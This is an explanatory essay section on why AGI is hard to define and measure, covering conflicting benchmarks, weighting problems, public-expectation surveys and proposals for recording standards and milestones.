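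On 28 October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI announced a revised agreement. As Scientific American describes it, Microsoft would keep its special access to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, and an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft also secured rights through 2032 to models developed after AGI. OpenAI therefore had a reason to favour an easy standard, and Microsoft had a reason to favour a hard one. The panel was a sensible response to this conflict, but the experts would still need to agree on what counts as AGI.

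For decades people suspected critics of raising the standard for intelligence to protect human pride. Companies that might lower it deserve the same suspicion. Brockman's company benefits when investors believe it has built AGI, and Huang's sells the chips that such systems run on. Their interests don't make them wrong, however. Agüera y Arcas reached a similar conclusion in 2023, well before Astra, and Chen and his colleagues later did so in an academic journal.

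### The case against a single scale

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the assumption, made in arguments about whether AI has reached the human level, that there is one scale of intelligence with people at some point on it. Like Legg and Hutter, they define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments, but they see no non-arbitrary way to decide how much each goal and environment should count.

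Changing the weights given to different subjects can reverse a ranking even when the scores stay the same. Suppose a machine scores 95 in mathematics and 40 in housework, and a person scores 50 and 90. If the two subjects count equally, the person is ahead by 70 to 67.5. If mathematics counts for 60 per cent, the machine is ahead by 73 to 66.

Two benchmark indexes ranked OpenAI's model Astra differently. Pixel Magazine reports that Epoch AI, a research group that combines more than 50 benchmarks into one index, placed Astra clearly first, ahead of 267 other models. Artificial Analysis, which uses a different selection of benchmarks, gave it 61 points, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and below Claude Fable 5.1, which had 66. Depending on the index, OpenAI had either taken the lead or made no overall progress since its previous model.

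Chilson and Schwitzgebel also object to using people as the standard. Humans learn languages easily but have tiny working memories and are slow at arithmetic. A different kind of mind will have different weaknesses, which may look absurd to us. Researchers can make an image-recognition program misidentify a photograph by altering it too slightly for people to notice. Critics have taken such errors as proof that the program understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. In their view, a single strange failure or excellent score is poor evidence of whether a system has general intelligence.

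If they are right, Chollet's criterion has a weakness. Testers can keep looking through tasks that people find easy until they find one the machine fails, and even a very capable machine might always fail some. A test could be equally unfair to people if it used only tasks that are easy for machines and hard for us.

Some comparisons of intelligence don't depend on how tasks are weighted. If one system is at least as good as another at every task and better at some, it comes out ahead whatever the weights. The choice of weights therefore matters less as machines overtake people at more tasks. A government deciding whether to retrain lorry drivers needs to know whether a machine can drive a lorry, which it can find out without measuring the machine's overall intelligence.

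### Has the public become complacent?

One survey suggests that the American public does not dismiss every achievement of AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports an Anthropic survey in which 39 per cent of American adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91 per cent of Anthropic's own staff. People who dismissed everything AI achieved would be unlikely to expect such an important discovery from it.

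Americans were much less likely to expect AI to take over their own work. Only 5 per cent of workers thought that by 2030 it could do at least 80 per cent of their current job, compared with more than half of Anthropic's staff. Similarly, AI researchers surveyed in 2023 expected machines to master every task long before every occupation. People may overlook how exposed their own jobs are. They may also know about parts of the job that outsiders miss, as Hinton did with radiology.

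Anthropic's staff see new models early, but they also have a stake in the company's success, so their answers are not a neutral measure of what others should believe. The survey also covered only one point in time, and showing that the public had grown complacent would require asking the same questions over several years. Todd found that the public had underestimated recent progress, but so had superforecasters, and underestimating progress does not show that someone was unconcerned.

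### Keeping standards on record

Anyone who proposes a test can reduce later arguments by writing down the date, the conditions, the pass mark and what a pass would show. Marcus and Brundage did most of this. It also helps to state which methods would not count. For example, someone who says in advance that a chess victory by brute-force search would prove little does not have to explain away such a victory later.

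Old standards should stay on record after people stop using them. AI Forecast Ledger keeps the original claims beside the results, including claims that embarrass the people who made them. The researcher surveys kept the wording of 32 tasks almost unchanged between 2022 and 2023, and retained tasks that machines might already have mastered. This made it possible to see that the expected dates had moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11. Benchmark designers could similarly run the old and new versions side by side for a while, so that a fall in scores would not be mistaken for a fall in ability.

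Criteria can stay fixed while the test questions stay secret. Sarma and colleagues recommend secret test sets, tests that add new questions every month, and evaluators who work outside the leading AI companies. These measures make it harder for a company to train a model for the test, but outsiders must then trust the evaluators, so it matters who they are. Aguilera Briones proposes recording who wrote a definition of AGI, who benefits from it, who certifies that a system meets it, and who may revise it. For the 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, such a record would have shown that OpenAI wrote the charter's definition and would also declare when AGI had been reached, which is why the outside panel was needed.

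Governments can also plan for advances in AI without first settling whether a system counts as AGI. Sarma and colleagues suggest that they commit in advance to reviewing their plans when AI reaches specific milestones, such as completing software projects that take several weeks or automating more than half of AI research. Officials can agree that a system has finished a project even if they disagree about whether it is intelligent.

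Forecasters can likewise replace "AGI" with a milestone that has practical consequences. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave this a 50 per cent chance before 2029. By November all of them thought it would probably happen in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed AI development. Because the milestone stayed the same, readers could see how much the forecasts had changed in three months.
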